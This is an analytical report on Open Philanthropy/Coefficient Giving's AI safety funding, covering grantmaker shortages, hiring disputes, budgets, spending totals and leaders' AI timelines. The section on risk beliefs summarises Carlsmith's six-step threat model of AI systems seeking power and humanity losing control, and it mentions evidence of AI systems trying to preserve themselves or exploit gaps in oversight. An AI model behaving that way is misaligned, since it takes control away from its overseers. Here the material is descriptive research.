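Managers are scarce partly because the teams started late. Lawsen, one of Muehlhauser's recent hires in 2023, was a senior programme officer by 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. At Coefficient Giving, people of that grade run a programme area or a small team. If three years is enough to turn a good recruit into a manager, hiring in 2021, as Muehlhauser wishes he had done, might have given him more managers by 2024. The delay would then have reduced the number of people he could hire later, as well as the number he hired at the time. Lawsen is only one case,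 though, and he may have risen unusually fast.

Senior outsiders were hard to find because, as Berger pointed out, few other funders had worked on catastrophic risks, so the professional community to recruit from was smaller than in his organisation's other fields. Staff predicted in 2023 that the technical posts would draw many fewer applicants than comparable research jobs at AI companies, which paid more and were better known to potential applicants.

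In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving's published pay scale for a senior programme officer went up to $319,500 a year. Berger said that some of the people he was trying to recruit could earn millions at a company. A candidate who thinks the two jobs equally useful could easily choose the company for the pay. The pay gap explains less about the generalist posts, since most applicants for those probably do not have such offers.

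Some candidates doubt that joining a funder is the best use of their time. Darius Meissner, who became the GCR division's chief of staff in April 2026, spoke to more than 30 people in AI safety and biosecurity before accepting. Many expected bureaucracy and asked whether he would do more good working on the problems directly. Meissner later decided they were wrong, but he said so in an article meant to attract recruits.

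In 2023, a participant in the *AMA* likened Open Philanthropy to Harvard and relayed complaints that it took other organisations' best candidates. A member of the governance team replied that Open Philanthropy recruited more easily than many nonprofits, though perhaps less easily than the leading AI companies. This makes a weak field of candidates a less convincing explanation for the unfilled posts, because smaller, poorer groups were hiring from the same field. The mood may have changed since then.

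The selection process also loses people. In 2023 it often took two to three months from application to decision, with several tests and interviews. Phil Zealley, who leads recruitment, described the current method in Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026). After an initial application review, most candidates take a work test, which staff grade without knowing who took it. Coefficient Giving pays candidates for the test, which can take five hours, and grading a full round can take a week.

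Zealley accepts that the method is slow, and says the organisation would sometimes rather lose a candidate than hire without good information. He thinks it is useful when a test leads someone to withdraw because they dislike the work. Blind grading also protects people without connections, and staff said in 2023 that only a minority of hires had come through referrals or networking. But strong candidates with other offers may not wait three months, and they are often the people a short-staffed team most needs.

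### The dispute over who is wanted

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger and the reader who had named five organisations in need of money, challenged Muehlhauser on 17 May 2026. A dated copy of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* shows that the spring round was originally due to close that day. Alexander had earlier asked Hazell why funders did not hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for effective altruist charities. Hazell replied that the scarce people were relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years' experience, and focused on AI safety.

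Alexander replied that if that was true, the appeals ought to make it clear. Otherwise thousands of capable people would put great effort into applying, only to learn that the organisation wanted none of them. He had stopped urging friends to apply, even when they seemed suitable.

He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another AI safety funder, which recruits people familiar with the field as temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him. They investigate for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. He argued that this is either easy enough for Coefficient Giving to copy or so hard that SFF is doing harm and should stop. Muehlhauser answered that SFF, as far as he knew, mostly judges the applications it receives, while he wanted new staff mainly for strategy and active grantmaking. The distinction is fair, but it does not explain why temporary staff could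 not take on some of the ordinary applications and renewals in his queue.

Muehlhauser partly disagreed with Hazell about seniority. He wrote that senior posts and some specialist ones require years of experience, but that generalist posts often suit people straight out of university. He named four young recruits who had all moved a great deal of money within 18 months. Hazell clarified that he did not think grantmakers had to be senior. He said that experienced people were the tighter constraint because they could manage others, and that many bright, committed applicants he had seen lacked other traits the job needs.

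The advertised grades partly support Alexander's suspicion. In 2023 the generalist governance post was open to programme associates, the grade at which Hazell, one of Muehlhauser's own examples, had started. In 2026 the lowest of the four advertised grades was senior programme associate. A new graduate might still get such a post, though, and Coefficient Giving described some of its generalist jobs as open to people early in their careers.

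A commenter then posted what they said was the rejection email for the spring round. According to the email, Coefficient Giving had received over 1,500 applications, or about 150 per post if there were ten posts. The commenter took this to show that the shortage was imaginary. Another critic had already accused organisations in the field of encouraging people with no chance to apply so that they could boast about low acceptance rates.

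Muehlhauser's complaint of too few applications is compatible with the total of 1,500. He wrote before the extended deadline, and in the 2023 round staff had noted that many people apply at the last moment. He may also have been thinking of particular posts, such as the China specialist, who had to be fluent in Mandarin. With 1,500 applications, it is hard to argue that the organisation could not attract applicants. Its difficulty was finding people it was willing to hire, and how many it found is not public.

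The critics had a stronger case about the invitation. On the forum, Coefficient Giving told readers that most posts called for strong general judgment and urged them not to rule themselves out. The email, however, listed meaningful earlier exposure to AI safety, biosecurity or a neighbouring field first among the things that had helped candidates stand out. The full job description did list familiarity with the field first among its criteria, so a careful applicant had fair warning, but someone who read only the forum notice could easily have overrated their chances. A broad invitation may reach unusual candidates who would otherwise hold back, but the burden falls mostly on the many applicants who have little chance.

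Other commenters criticized the hiring standard. Muehlhauser had estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. They asked why someone slightly below the standard shouldn't be hired if that money would otherwise go unspent. One suggested hiring more managers so that each team could take on more junior staff. Another proposed setting a reasonable standard and choosing at random among everyone who met it.

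Muehlhauser said there were several reasons for the high standard but named only the shortage of managers' time. Another may be that a weaker grantmaker would allocate the same money less well. A bad grant can do damage, and managers would have to check their work more closely. 80,000 Hours similarly attributes funders' difficulty in hiring to their high standards for whom they trust with millions of dollars.

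This defence weakens the $30 million estimate as a measure of the loss from each unfilled post. If only an excellent recruit can spend the money well, the loss from not hiring the next person on the list is much smaller. If the next person could spend most of it nearly as well, the hiring standard looks too high. Coefficient Giving could help settle this by hiring a few people who narrowly missed the standard and comparing their grants with those of colleagues who met it. Neither Muehlhauser nor his critics cited such a comparison.

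### Pay, referrals and training

In 2023 Open Philanthropy used a salary survey of large foundations to set pay, aiming for the 75th percentile. It wanted to compete with other foundations, universities and the better-paying nonprofits, but not with technology or finance. A reader objected that nonprofits were paying some technical safety researchers up to about $400,000. Open Philanthropy agreed that these jobs were a reasonable comparison, moderately raised the advertised pay of its technical associates and planned a separate scale for the technical team.

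Pay for a comparable governance post rose little. A senior programme associate working remotely would have started on $143,659 in 2023. The lowest starting pay for the same grade in 2026 was $151,800, about 6 per cent more before inflation. Pay reached $189,000 in some teams and cities. The technical team had a separate pay scale, but it did not recruit in the spring round, so the scales advertised then do not show how high its pay went.

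In March 2024, Berger advertised a $5,000 referral reward for anyone whose recommendation led to a hire, and the amount was also unchanged in 2026. Outsiders can claim it too, but it is unlikely to persuade someone like Alexander, who objected that his friends' applications would be wasted.

Coefficient Giving has put more effort into searching for candidates. By early 2026 it had two full-time staff looking for people from a wider range of backgrounds, and others were searching LinkedIn and talent databases. It also keeps a form for people who want to be considered for future posts, and has occasionally created a job for someone who filled it in. In the summer it advertised for several recruiters, including headhunting specialists. Berger had written in its annual letter that he aimed to add about 70 staff across the organisation in 2026.

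Until recently, prospective grantmakers had almost nowhere to train. 80,000 Hours found no well-developed route into grantmaking and advised people to gain experience first in a related job, such as research assistant to a grantmaker. It also identified two programmes. The Astra Fellowship, run by the AI safety centre Constellation, has included strategy and governance projects linked to grantmaking. Ambitious Impact, which helps people start charities, teaches grantmaking along with other philanthropic skills.

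BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, may soon offer one called AI Safety Grantmaking Fundamentals. The post *What's wrong with grantmaking* describes work on the course. Its author was trying to recruit practising grantmakers to help write the curriculum, but noted that they are very busy.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested that people start by making very small grants or working part-time, and that funders give larger budgets to those who do well. Applicants who narrowly missed a job could be sent to such schemes instead of getting a form rejection letter. Managers could then judge people on real decisions, which may be better evidence than a five-hour test, but they would still have to find time to supervise those who passed.

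## Budgets and spending: what was available and what was given

Extra grantmakers can raise spending only if donors have money for them to give. At the start of 2022, money seemed plentiful. In March, the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of the longtermist community wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement* that most of the grants it wanted to make would probably clear the funding bar. It was therefore spending less time on evaluation and more on finding new applicants, and hiring so that it could give away more.

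### The crash and the new bar

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half over 2022, in large part because Moskovitz held so much stock in Meta, Facebook's parent company. They later regained half of the loss, and in March 2024 Berger put them about 25 per cent below their level at the end of 2021.

Open Philanthropy had expected the FTX Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars to work on catastrophic risks. After the fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of all future money for these causes by more than half. Berger assumed that returns in such fields are roughly logarithmic, so that each 1 per cent rise in funding does the same amount of good. Under that assumption, halving total funding doubles the good done by the next dollar. On this reasoning, the collapse strengthened the case for moving money toward catastrophic risks at a time when Open Philanthropy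 had less money to give.

During the pause on new GCR commitments, which lasted about two months, staff kept making urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear any future bar. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained how he had set the new bar. Each team lead ranked the team's grants from the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky merged these lists and included some grants by FTX funders. He divided the combined list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything down to a given tier. He then compared that cost with the yearly spending that would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years.

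Under the new rule, staff would fund anything as good as the first four tiers. They would fund tier 5 only under certain conditions, including that the grant did not take too long to investigate. About 40 per cent of the money that Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams had granted in those 18 months would have qualified outright, and another 30 per cent might have. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the total share that would have qualified was 55 per cent.

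Even then the teams had money to spare. Karnofsky estimated that longtermist spending could roughly double before it would exhaust the capital within about 20 years. At a real return of 5 per cent, which he used as an example, spending about 8 per cent of the starting capital each year would exhaust it in 20 years. If spending could double before reaching that level, it was about 4 per cent, less than the assumed return, so the capital would have kept growing. He had also planned cautiously, assuming that longtermist work would get only 30 to 50 per cent of Open Philanthropy's funds.

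The higher bar added to the staff's work. If only 55 per cent of past grants by value would still qualify, a team has to review about 1.8 times as many projects of the same quality to spend the same amount. Some of these projects came from the FTX collapse, which left good organisations without a funder. For tier 5, Karnofsky had made staff time part of the rule, so a project could be refused a grant because it would take too long to investigate. Money and staff time were therefore linked in 2023, because the fall in assets helped to raise the bar, and the higher bar increased the staff hours needed for each dollar granted.

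Most of the visible cuts were to global health. Open Philanthropy had planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2022 but gave $350 million, according to Berger, and it later reduced the figure to $100 million a year. Berger explained that many global health grants are close to the funding bar, so raising it slightly rules out many of them, while the value of global catastrophic risk grants varies much more. Open Philanthropy's total giving still grew, from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022 and over $750 million in 2023.

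The internal review that followed led to a decision to keep the higher GCR bar and roughly double GCR spending over the next few years, if staff could find enough good projects. Berger estimated that the supply of projects above the bar had been growing by around 50 per cent a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. At that rate, supply would double in under two years, so the planned spending would not have to grow faster than supply. Yet GCR grants hardly rose in 2023. If staff capacity were the limit, one would expect this combination of spare capital, a growing supply of projects and flat spending.

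The review began at the end of 2022, and until it finished nobody knew how large the budgets would be. In March 2023 the leadership was about to look for someone to run grants against lead poisoning, but postponed the search because of this uncertainty. Berger did not report a similar delay on the AI teams, and Cotra was already hiring privately that spring. Still, the example shows how uncertainty about budgets can lead to a staff shortage a year later.

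Berger wrote that by March 2025 Good Ventures was approaching the rate of giving that would let Tuna and Moskovitz spend their fortune within their lifetimes. But a year later, in Coefficient Giving's annual letter, he described the foundation as "eager to accelerate". Nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026, though some still competed with one another for money. Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $200 million in 2025, more than double the 2024 total.

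The leaders also expected the AI boom to bring much more philanthropy. In her September update for Coefficient Giving, Oehlsen gave this as a reason to spend sooner, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums well. Her argument is roughly the FTX reasoning in reverse, since a dollar saved now is worth less if much more money will arrive later. The growth in 2026 therefore coincided with a bigger budget and a weaker reason to save, as well as more hiring.

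### What Good Ventures declined to fund

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a few sub-causes and, by default, would not enter new ones in the near term. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants and less than 10 per cent of any focus area. It said the decision was not a judgment on the value of the work, and that it was probably passing up significant opportunities. It said it made the decision because every cause takes time and energy from its leaders, who had taken on too much.

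Moskovitz wrote in the comments under Berger's forum post *An update from Good Ventures* that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". He felt responsible for what his grants led to, and he had disagreed with the results too often to trust either the effective altruism community or Open Philanthropy by default. He preferred to leave some good undone. The donors thus had their own capacity limit, which Open Philanthropy could not relax by hiring grantmakers.

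Good Ventures' decision to leave some areas affected peripheral parts of AI work. Commenters named digital minds as one of those areas, alongside wild animals and invertebrates. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* includes a guess that the decision had cost Rethink Priorities, a research group, significant money for work on digital sentience. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure complained that his group could no longer get grants even though it worked on AI safety, and he called the policy a blacklist. Berger accepted that his staff would face somewhat more constraints, but said they would disagree about how serious these were. By contrast, Moskovitz wrote that AI safety in general deserved more of the donors' attention.

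Muehlhauser confirmed in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures also did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said this did not hold the work back, because his team recommended such projects to other donors, who had millions and perhaps tens of millions of dollars available. He blamed a shortage of projects instead, saying that his team had searched for years and found only a few that were good enough. He later said that the field as a whole was short of grantmakers.

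A critic in the thread replied that Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do good work there, partly because of its own earlier choices. If so, grantmakers with other contacts might have found more to fund, and the shortage of projects was really a shortage of the right staff. Neither side listed the projects that Muehlhauser's team had considered.

Groups that Good Ventures would not support were short of money. Benjamin Todd guessed, in 80,000 Hours' *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, that they could reach only about 25 per cent of the field's philanthropic capital. He estimated that they had faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in a recent SFF grant round. The restrictions mattered much less for Open Philanthropy's own totals. They removed less than a tenth of any focus area, a small amount compared with the portfolio's later doubling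 within a year.

Good Ventures has since relaxed its position. In October 2025, Berger announced that it would consider work on digital minds and was open to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and to a few smaller areas, case by case. He did not think the change was large in practice, because his organisation already worked so much with other donors.

### Technical safety and governance

Donors gave a total of around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours. No yearly total for Open Philanthropy's AI grants from 2019 to 2021 appears to be public. The closest available figure is Berger's statement that grants across the GCR portfolio grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, but that portfolio also includes biosecurity and community building. Much of the growth must therefore have come before the first public complaints about staffing in 2023.

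Two figures for Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants in 2022 differ widely. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million that year, and she had recommended a similar sum by October 2023. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) gives totals of $62.1 million for 2022 and $43.4 million for 2023, excluding evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do.

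22tom, a LessWrong user, and Cotra were probably counting different things. 22tom spent a few hours with Open Philanthropy's public grants database. He took every grant filed under risks from advanced AI, removed those he judged to be policy, and sorted the rest mostly by name. His total therefore includes forecasting, field-building and grants with several purposes, and he warned that his sorting contained errors. Cotra had inside knowledge of the grants, but she gave a round estimate and did not say exactly what it covered.

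Cotra's figures and 22tom's count show different trends. By Cotra's figures, technical giving was level or rising when she took over, and the $40 million to $50 million that Open Philanthropy later reported for 2024 was a clear increase. By 22tom's count, giving for work other than evaluations fell by 30 per cent in 2023. He found $28 million of technical grants in 2024 up to late October, 68 per cent of it for evaluations, and projected a fall of more than 80 per cent since 2022 in everything else. On his tally, spending was shrinking while the leaders were saying they wanted to give more. This could have happened because staff were short, or because Open Philanthropy had lost faith in older lines of research, as Berger said it had.

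Open Philanthropy's own figures for 2024 also differ. In March 2025 Berger said it had committed roughly $50 million to technical research projects, about half of it for better benchmarks of AI agents. The figure was $40 million in Open Philanthropy's hiring notice of late 2025 and $46 million in Berger's 2026 letter. Nobody has explained the gap. Rounding could account for part of it, as could counting a grant under another team or in another year.

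All three starting figures imply rapid growth in 2025, when technical giving reached $157 million across more than 200 grants. That total is about 3.1 times the highest starting figure and 3.9 times the lowest. The hiring notice had forecast only a little over $130 million, so growth quickened toward the end of the year, or at least exceeded what staff expected.

Coefficient Giving published no comparable series for governance, only the team's 2025 total of over $140 million. That was nearly as much as the technical safety total for 2025, but outsiders can't tell how fast governance funding had grown.

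| Year | Technical safety, from staff | Technical safety, outside tally | Governance | AI portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $25 million | $62 million without evaluations | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2023 | About $25 million by October | $43 million without evaluations | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2024 | $40 million to $50 million | $28 million by late October, with evaluations | Unknown | $168 million |
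| 2025 | $157 million | Unknown | Over $140 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Over $1 billion expected |

### The AI portfolio and the gaps between totals

The figures in the last column come from Oehlsen, who described them as commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building but did not mention governance. They seem more likely to include governance than to exclude it, because she introduced them as an account of the AI work she leads and gave a grant by the governance team as one of her examples. If they include governance, it and technical safety together made up at least $297 million of the $351 million in 2025, leaving at most $54 million for capacity building and everything else. If they exclude governance, Coefficient Giving's full AI total for that year was above $490 million.

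80,000 Hours reported that Coefficient Giving gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025. Coefficient Giving supplied the figure privately, so nobody else can check what it covers. It could be the $416 million total for AI and biosecurity together, although 80,000 Hours presented it as money for AI safety alone. Alternatively, it may include governance grants or other donors' money that Oehlsen left out.

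Money from other donors makes the spending figures increasingly confusing. These donors supplied about 15 per cent of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and about a fifth in 2025. The public database generally omits their grants because Open Philanthropy did not want to take credit for them. This probably matters most in governance. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals AI governance* told applicants that the money might come from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists. When a critic wrote that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, and untrue of his team in particular.

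The database's categories can also make AI safety grants hard to find. In his review of 2022, Berger listed courses by BlueDot Impact under community growth, so a search for AI grants could miss money spent training people for AI safety. In October 2025 the programme changed its name from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI" (Coefficient Giving, *AI Program Update*, 2025). Anyone who repeats 22tom's exercise for later years will have to account for both names.

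The gap between commitments and payments may matter most for judging growth. A commitment counts in full in the year the funder makes it, even if the grantee receives the money over three years. When a funder moves from one-year to three-year grants of the same yearly size, its commitments triple at first while the amount its grantees can spend each year stays the same. Coefficient Giving has not published yearly payments for its AI portfolio, so it is impossible to tell how much of the recent rise comes from longer grants.

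### The largest grants of 2026

In March 2026 Berger was still warning that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. The spring recruitment notice forecast around $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together. In August Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. By September Oehlsen expected AI giving alone to pass $1 billion, and biosecurity had already received more than $150 million.

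A few very large grants account for much of this. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It was the funder's largest AI safety grant to date, and slightly more than its 200-odd technical grants of 2025 combined. Redwood Research received more than $70 million, and Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, received $68 million. Most of the GCR grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made date from 2026.

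| Recipient | Commitment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | 2 years | Over $35 million |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | 3 years | About $23 million |

The three grants total about $300 million, or 30 per cent of a $1 billion year. Without them the total would still be around $700 million, twice that of 2025. If the year ends at $1 billion, the eleven months other than August will average about $59 million, against $29 million a month in 2025. The comparison is a little uneven, because the 2025 figures still include that year's largest grants, but it makes a handful of exceptional decisions unlikely to explain the whole increase.

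Multi-year terms explain only part of the rise in these three grants. Epoch's $68 million is more than double what it received in the previous four years, so its yearly funding has risen to at least 2.7 times its earlier level. It plans to roughly triple its capacity. Oehlsen wrote that grantmakers had encouraged Epoch and Redwood to bring bigger plans, which takes far less searching than finding a new founder.

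Resolution is harder to classify. A new organisation normally needs more investigation than a renewal, and Coefficient Giving has not said how many staff hours went into this grant. Still, a single grant of this size can change the yearly total by more than the entire technical programme did a year earlier. The 2027 total may fall by as much, since neither Epoch nor Redwood should need a full renewal that year, but a drop in new commitments would not mean that either had less to spend.

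## Recorded beliefs about AI timelines and risk

Coefficient Giving's leaders may also have raised their AI spending because they changed their minds about AI. A funder might come to think that transformative AI will arrive soon, that it is dangerous, or that grants can reduce the danger. Each of these beliefs can change without the others. Someone who expects a disaster within three years but thinks nothing can prevent it has no reason to give more.

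In a simplified model, the beliefs multiply:

value of a grant = chance that AI arrives while the grant can help × chance of catastrophe if it does × share of that risk the grant removes

Suppose a grant can help only if transformative AI arrives by 2036. A funder who raises their estimate of that chance from 15 to 35 per cent should value the grant about 2.3 times as highly as before. If their timelines instead stay the same but they come to think the research is ten times as effective, they should value the grant ten times as highly.

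It also matters whose mind changed, because the researchers Open Philanthropy employed to forecast AI only advised. The leadership recommended budgets, and Tuna and Moskovitz had the final say over their own money.

### The researchers who advised

Cotra was one of these researchers before she made grants. In a report she posted in 2020, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, largely by comparison with the human brain, and when someone could afford it. She recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that she had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15 per cent. Her median was about 2050, meaning she thought it as likely as not by then.

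In August 2022, Ajeya Cotra estimated a 15 per cent chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2030 and a 35 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2036. Her earlier estimate for 2036 was about 15 per cent. Her median had moved to about 2040.

Her main reason was that she had set a lower threshold. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including science. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would speed up everything else. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI researchers that made the field ten times faster would need one. She had also underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Progress on some benchmarks had also exceeded forecasters' predictions, but much of her change came from rethinking the problem. Her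 colleagues may not have changed their minds at the same time.

Cotra thought the update should in theory move money toward AI from areas such as biosecurity. She wrote that in practice it would not, because Open Philanthropy had already wanted to spend more and was held back by "a lack of capacity for seeking out and evaluating possible grants". She wrote this a year before the recruitment posts of 2023 and two months before she began making grants herself, so she was not advertising for staff. Berger, looking back on the same year, blamed the supply of opportunities instead.

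If Cotra was right, shorter timelines could raise spending only indirectly while staff were the limit. She expected that, in practice, her update would mainly lead her to press people harder to work on AI safety.

She later moved to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and could then influence Coefficient Giving's budgets only from outside. She kept testing her predictions. Her forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (February 2026), she judged that her January forecasts for software engineering were already much too conservative.

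Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, studied the danger. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand power and outperform people at important tasks.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive.
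4. Some of the systems in use seek power in very damaging ways.
5. Humanity permanently loses control to them.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps held. Multiplied together, the probabilities came to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised this estimate to more than 10 per cent.

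Carlsmith's estimate multiplies six probabilities, so it could have doubled through small changes to each. To illustrate with round numbers that are not Carlsmith's own, six steps at 60 per cent each give a total of about 5 per cent, while six at 70 per cent give about 12 per cent. He called his estimate highly unstable. It also combines timelines with risk, since the first step depends on when the technology arrives, and he did not say in the note he added to his abstract which steps he had revised.

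In the forum post that introduced the work, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Joe Carlsmith described the views as his own and not Open Philanthropy's. His figure therefore cannot be taken as the organisation's belief, though critics have used it that way.

### Karnofsky's odds

Holden Karnofsky is the only decision-maker who both oversaw the AI work, from 2016 to 2022, and published probabilities. In 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. *Where AI forecasting stands today* (Karnofsky 2021) summarised several forecasting reports, many of which Open Philanthropy had produced to guide its longtermist grants. That year he put the chance of transformative AI at at least 10 per cent by 2036 and 50 per cent by 2060.

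In December 2025, after leaving the organisation, he revisited these figures in response to a public challenge. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of letting overly long timelines and low estimates of risk control its funding. Yudkowsky has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, and MIRI, the research institute where he works, had sought funding from Open Philanthropy. He cited Cotra's 2020 median and Carlsmith's 5 per cent as typical of the organisation's views.

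Karnofsky replied in Yudkowsky's thread that he now gave transformative AI a better than even chance by 2031 or so. He accepted that his old timelines might count as bad, but disputed that they had led to bad decisions. He had thought a 10 to 50 per cent chance by 2036 was plenty of reason to act urgently, and had spent considerable time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten years, five years or three. He also disagreed that it should have measured itself by how much money it could give away.

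In late 2022 he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent. By December 2025 he would have lowered the upper limit to perhaps 50 per cent, even though he expected the technology decades sooner than he had in 2021.

Other people in the thread supported part of his defence. One thought it fair to say that Open Philanthropy in 2020 had a median AI timeline of about 30 years and saw a 10 per cent chance of ruin. But this commenter doubted that those figures affected technical grants much, because people prefer to prepare for AI arriving early, when they expect to have more influence. Another believed that most AI safety money had gone to work on nearer and more dangerous scenarios than those figures imply.

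These recollections come from people with some stake in the answer, but a document from 2016 supports them. Karnofsky wrote then that if he had not believed there was a 10 per cent chance of advanced AI within 20 years, AI would probably still be a focus area but a lower priority. So a modest probability of early arrival was influencing priorities long before the recent growth. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and believed that funders who think disaster is remote tend to pay for papers that do more harm than good.

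### Berger, Oehlsen and the donors

Berger, who had spent most of his career at Coefficient Giving on global health and American policy, became sole chief executive in July 2023 after Karnofsky stepped down. In the organisation's annual letter of March 2026, he recalled initially doubting that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. The handover may therefore have put a more sceptical person in charge just as people throughout the organisation were shortening their AI timelines.

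Berger's view then changed over several years. In March 2024 he wrote that rapid advances had led him to expect more transformative outcomes from AI, and so to think it more important to avoid bad ones, though he did not say that AI had become more likely to go wrong. He added that some colleagues were less surprised because they had already assumed that such breakthroughs were likely.

A year later, Berger linked his open question of whether Good Ventures should spend faster to AI timelines, which seemed to have shortened. He still expected the most likely results of AI progress to be profoundly positive, but spending money to prevent a catastrophe can be worthwhile even if it isn't the most likely outcome.

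By March 2026 he was struck that people with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had. At the start of each of the previous few years he had half expected progress to slow, but it had not. Continued fast progress now seemed to him the default. In a footnote he conceded that bubbles also form when people extrapolate this way.

Oehlsen reported in Coefficient Giving's September 2026 update that her timelines had shortened too. She attributed the change to rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, the leading companies' revenue growth, and her own daily use of AI. She did not give her old or new estimate, or say when she had changed her mind. She also thought most of the work was worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off.

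Tuna's and Moskovitz's beliefs matter most, but there seems to be no public record of their timelines. Moskovitz said that AI safety deserved more of the donors' attention, but he didn't give a timeline in that remark.

| Date | Person and role at the time | Belief | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky, head of the AI work | Transformative AI by 2036 | At least 10% |
| 2020 | Cotra, researcher | Transformative AI | 15% by 2036; median about 2050 |
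| April 2021 | Carlsmith, researcher | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5% |
| November 2021 | Karnofsky, co-chief executive | Transformative AI | At least 10% by 2036; 50% by 2060 |
| May 2022 | Carlsmith, researcher | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Over 10% |
| August 2022 | Cotra, researcher | Transformative AI | 35% by 2036; median about 2040 |
| March 2024 | Berger, chief executive | AI matters more than he had thought | No figure |
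| March 2025 | Berger, chief executive | Faster spending is an open question | No figure |
| December 2025 | Karnofsky, no longer at the organisation | Transformative AI by about 2031 | Over 50% |
| March 2026 | Berger, chief executive | People with short timelines predicted better | No figure |
| September 2026 | Oehlsen, president | Her timelines have shortened | No figure |

Everyone who published probabilities had left by the end of 2025, and the people now in charge say only which way their views have moved.

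### Whether grants can help

Berger had partly blamed disappointing research for the small technical budget of 2024. By March 2025, he expected researchers to be able to test specific predictions of risk on more capable AI systems and improve their countermeasures. He thought there was already suggestive but not conclusive evidence of long-predicted problems, such as systems trying to preserve themselves or exploit gaps in human oversight. He expected the returns to technical research to keep growing for several years. In his 2026 letter, he wrote that the leadership had recognized in early 2025 that such research had become more tractable.

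Better AI systems can change all three beliefs at once. They suggest that transformative AI is nearer, they may behave in ways that make the danger more credible, and they give safety researchers something to experiment on. When a funder spends more in response to a new generation of systems, outsiders cannot easily tell which belief led to the increase.

Policy is a better test because Berger's view of the opportunities there worsened while timelines shortened. In early 2024 he saw new legislation, high-level international meetings and government AI safety institutes as signs that much more had become possible. A year later he called 2024 disappointing because California's governor had vetoed an AI safety bill, Congress had passed nothing significant, and an organised lobby had formed against regulation. A funder guided only by timelines would have treated policy and technical research alike,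 but Berger had become more hopeful about technical research and less hopeful about policy.

### The Short Timelines Special Projects team

Belief in shorter AI timelines had already affected staffing in 2024. Cotra gave up technical grantmaking that year, partly to plan for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years.

Early in 2025 the leaders made it a goal to prepare in case AI arrives soon, and Zabel took charge of the work. Oehlsen says the Short Timelines Special Projects team launched that year. Berger wrote in March 2026 that Zabel was still building the team and sorting through possible projects, so it was probably small throughout 2025.

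Coefficient Giving gave the team the mission of ensuring that money improves outcomes in a world of short AI timelines, if it can. The team can make grants, do research, start projects, recruit people for other organisations, and invest in or work with companies. It looked for recruits who understood AI strategy fairly deeply and would be happy to move between unrelated problems. Grants are less central to it than to the other AI teams, so the amount it gives away would be a poor measure of its work.

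The team is better evidence of what the leaders believed than a sentence in an annual letter, because it uses scarce senior staff. But it doesn't show that they expected AI to arrive soon. Oehlsen described the other AI teams as hedging across different timelines, and Berger described a diversified approach that would hold up in many possible futures. The leaders could have justified a dedicated team just by thinking that early arrival was likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky had asked similar questions years earlier, and the team gave the subject a permanent staff.

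### Forecasts from outside

Outside forecasts can show whether the leaders were responding to evidence that had also persuaded other people. No single forecast series covers the whole period with the same definition, but several medians allow a rough comparison.

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Eight staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2034 |
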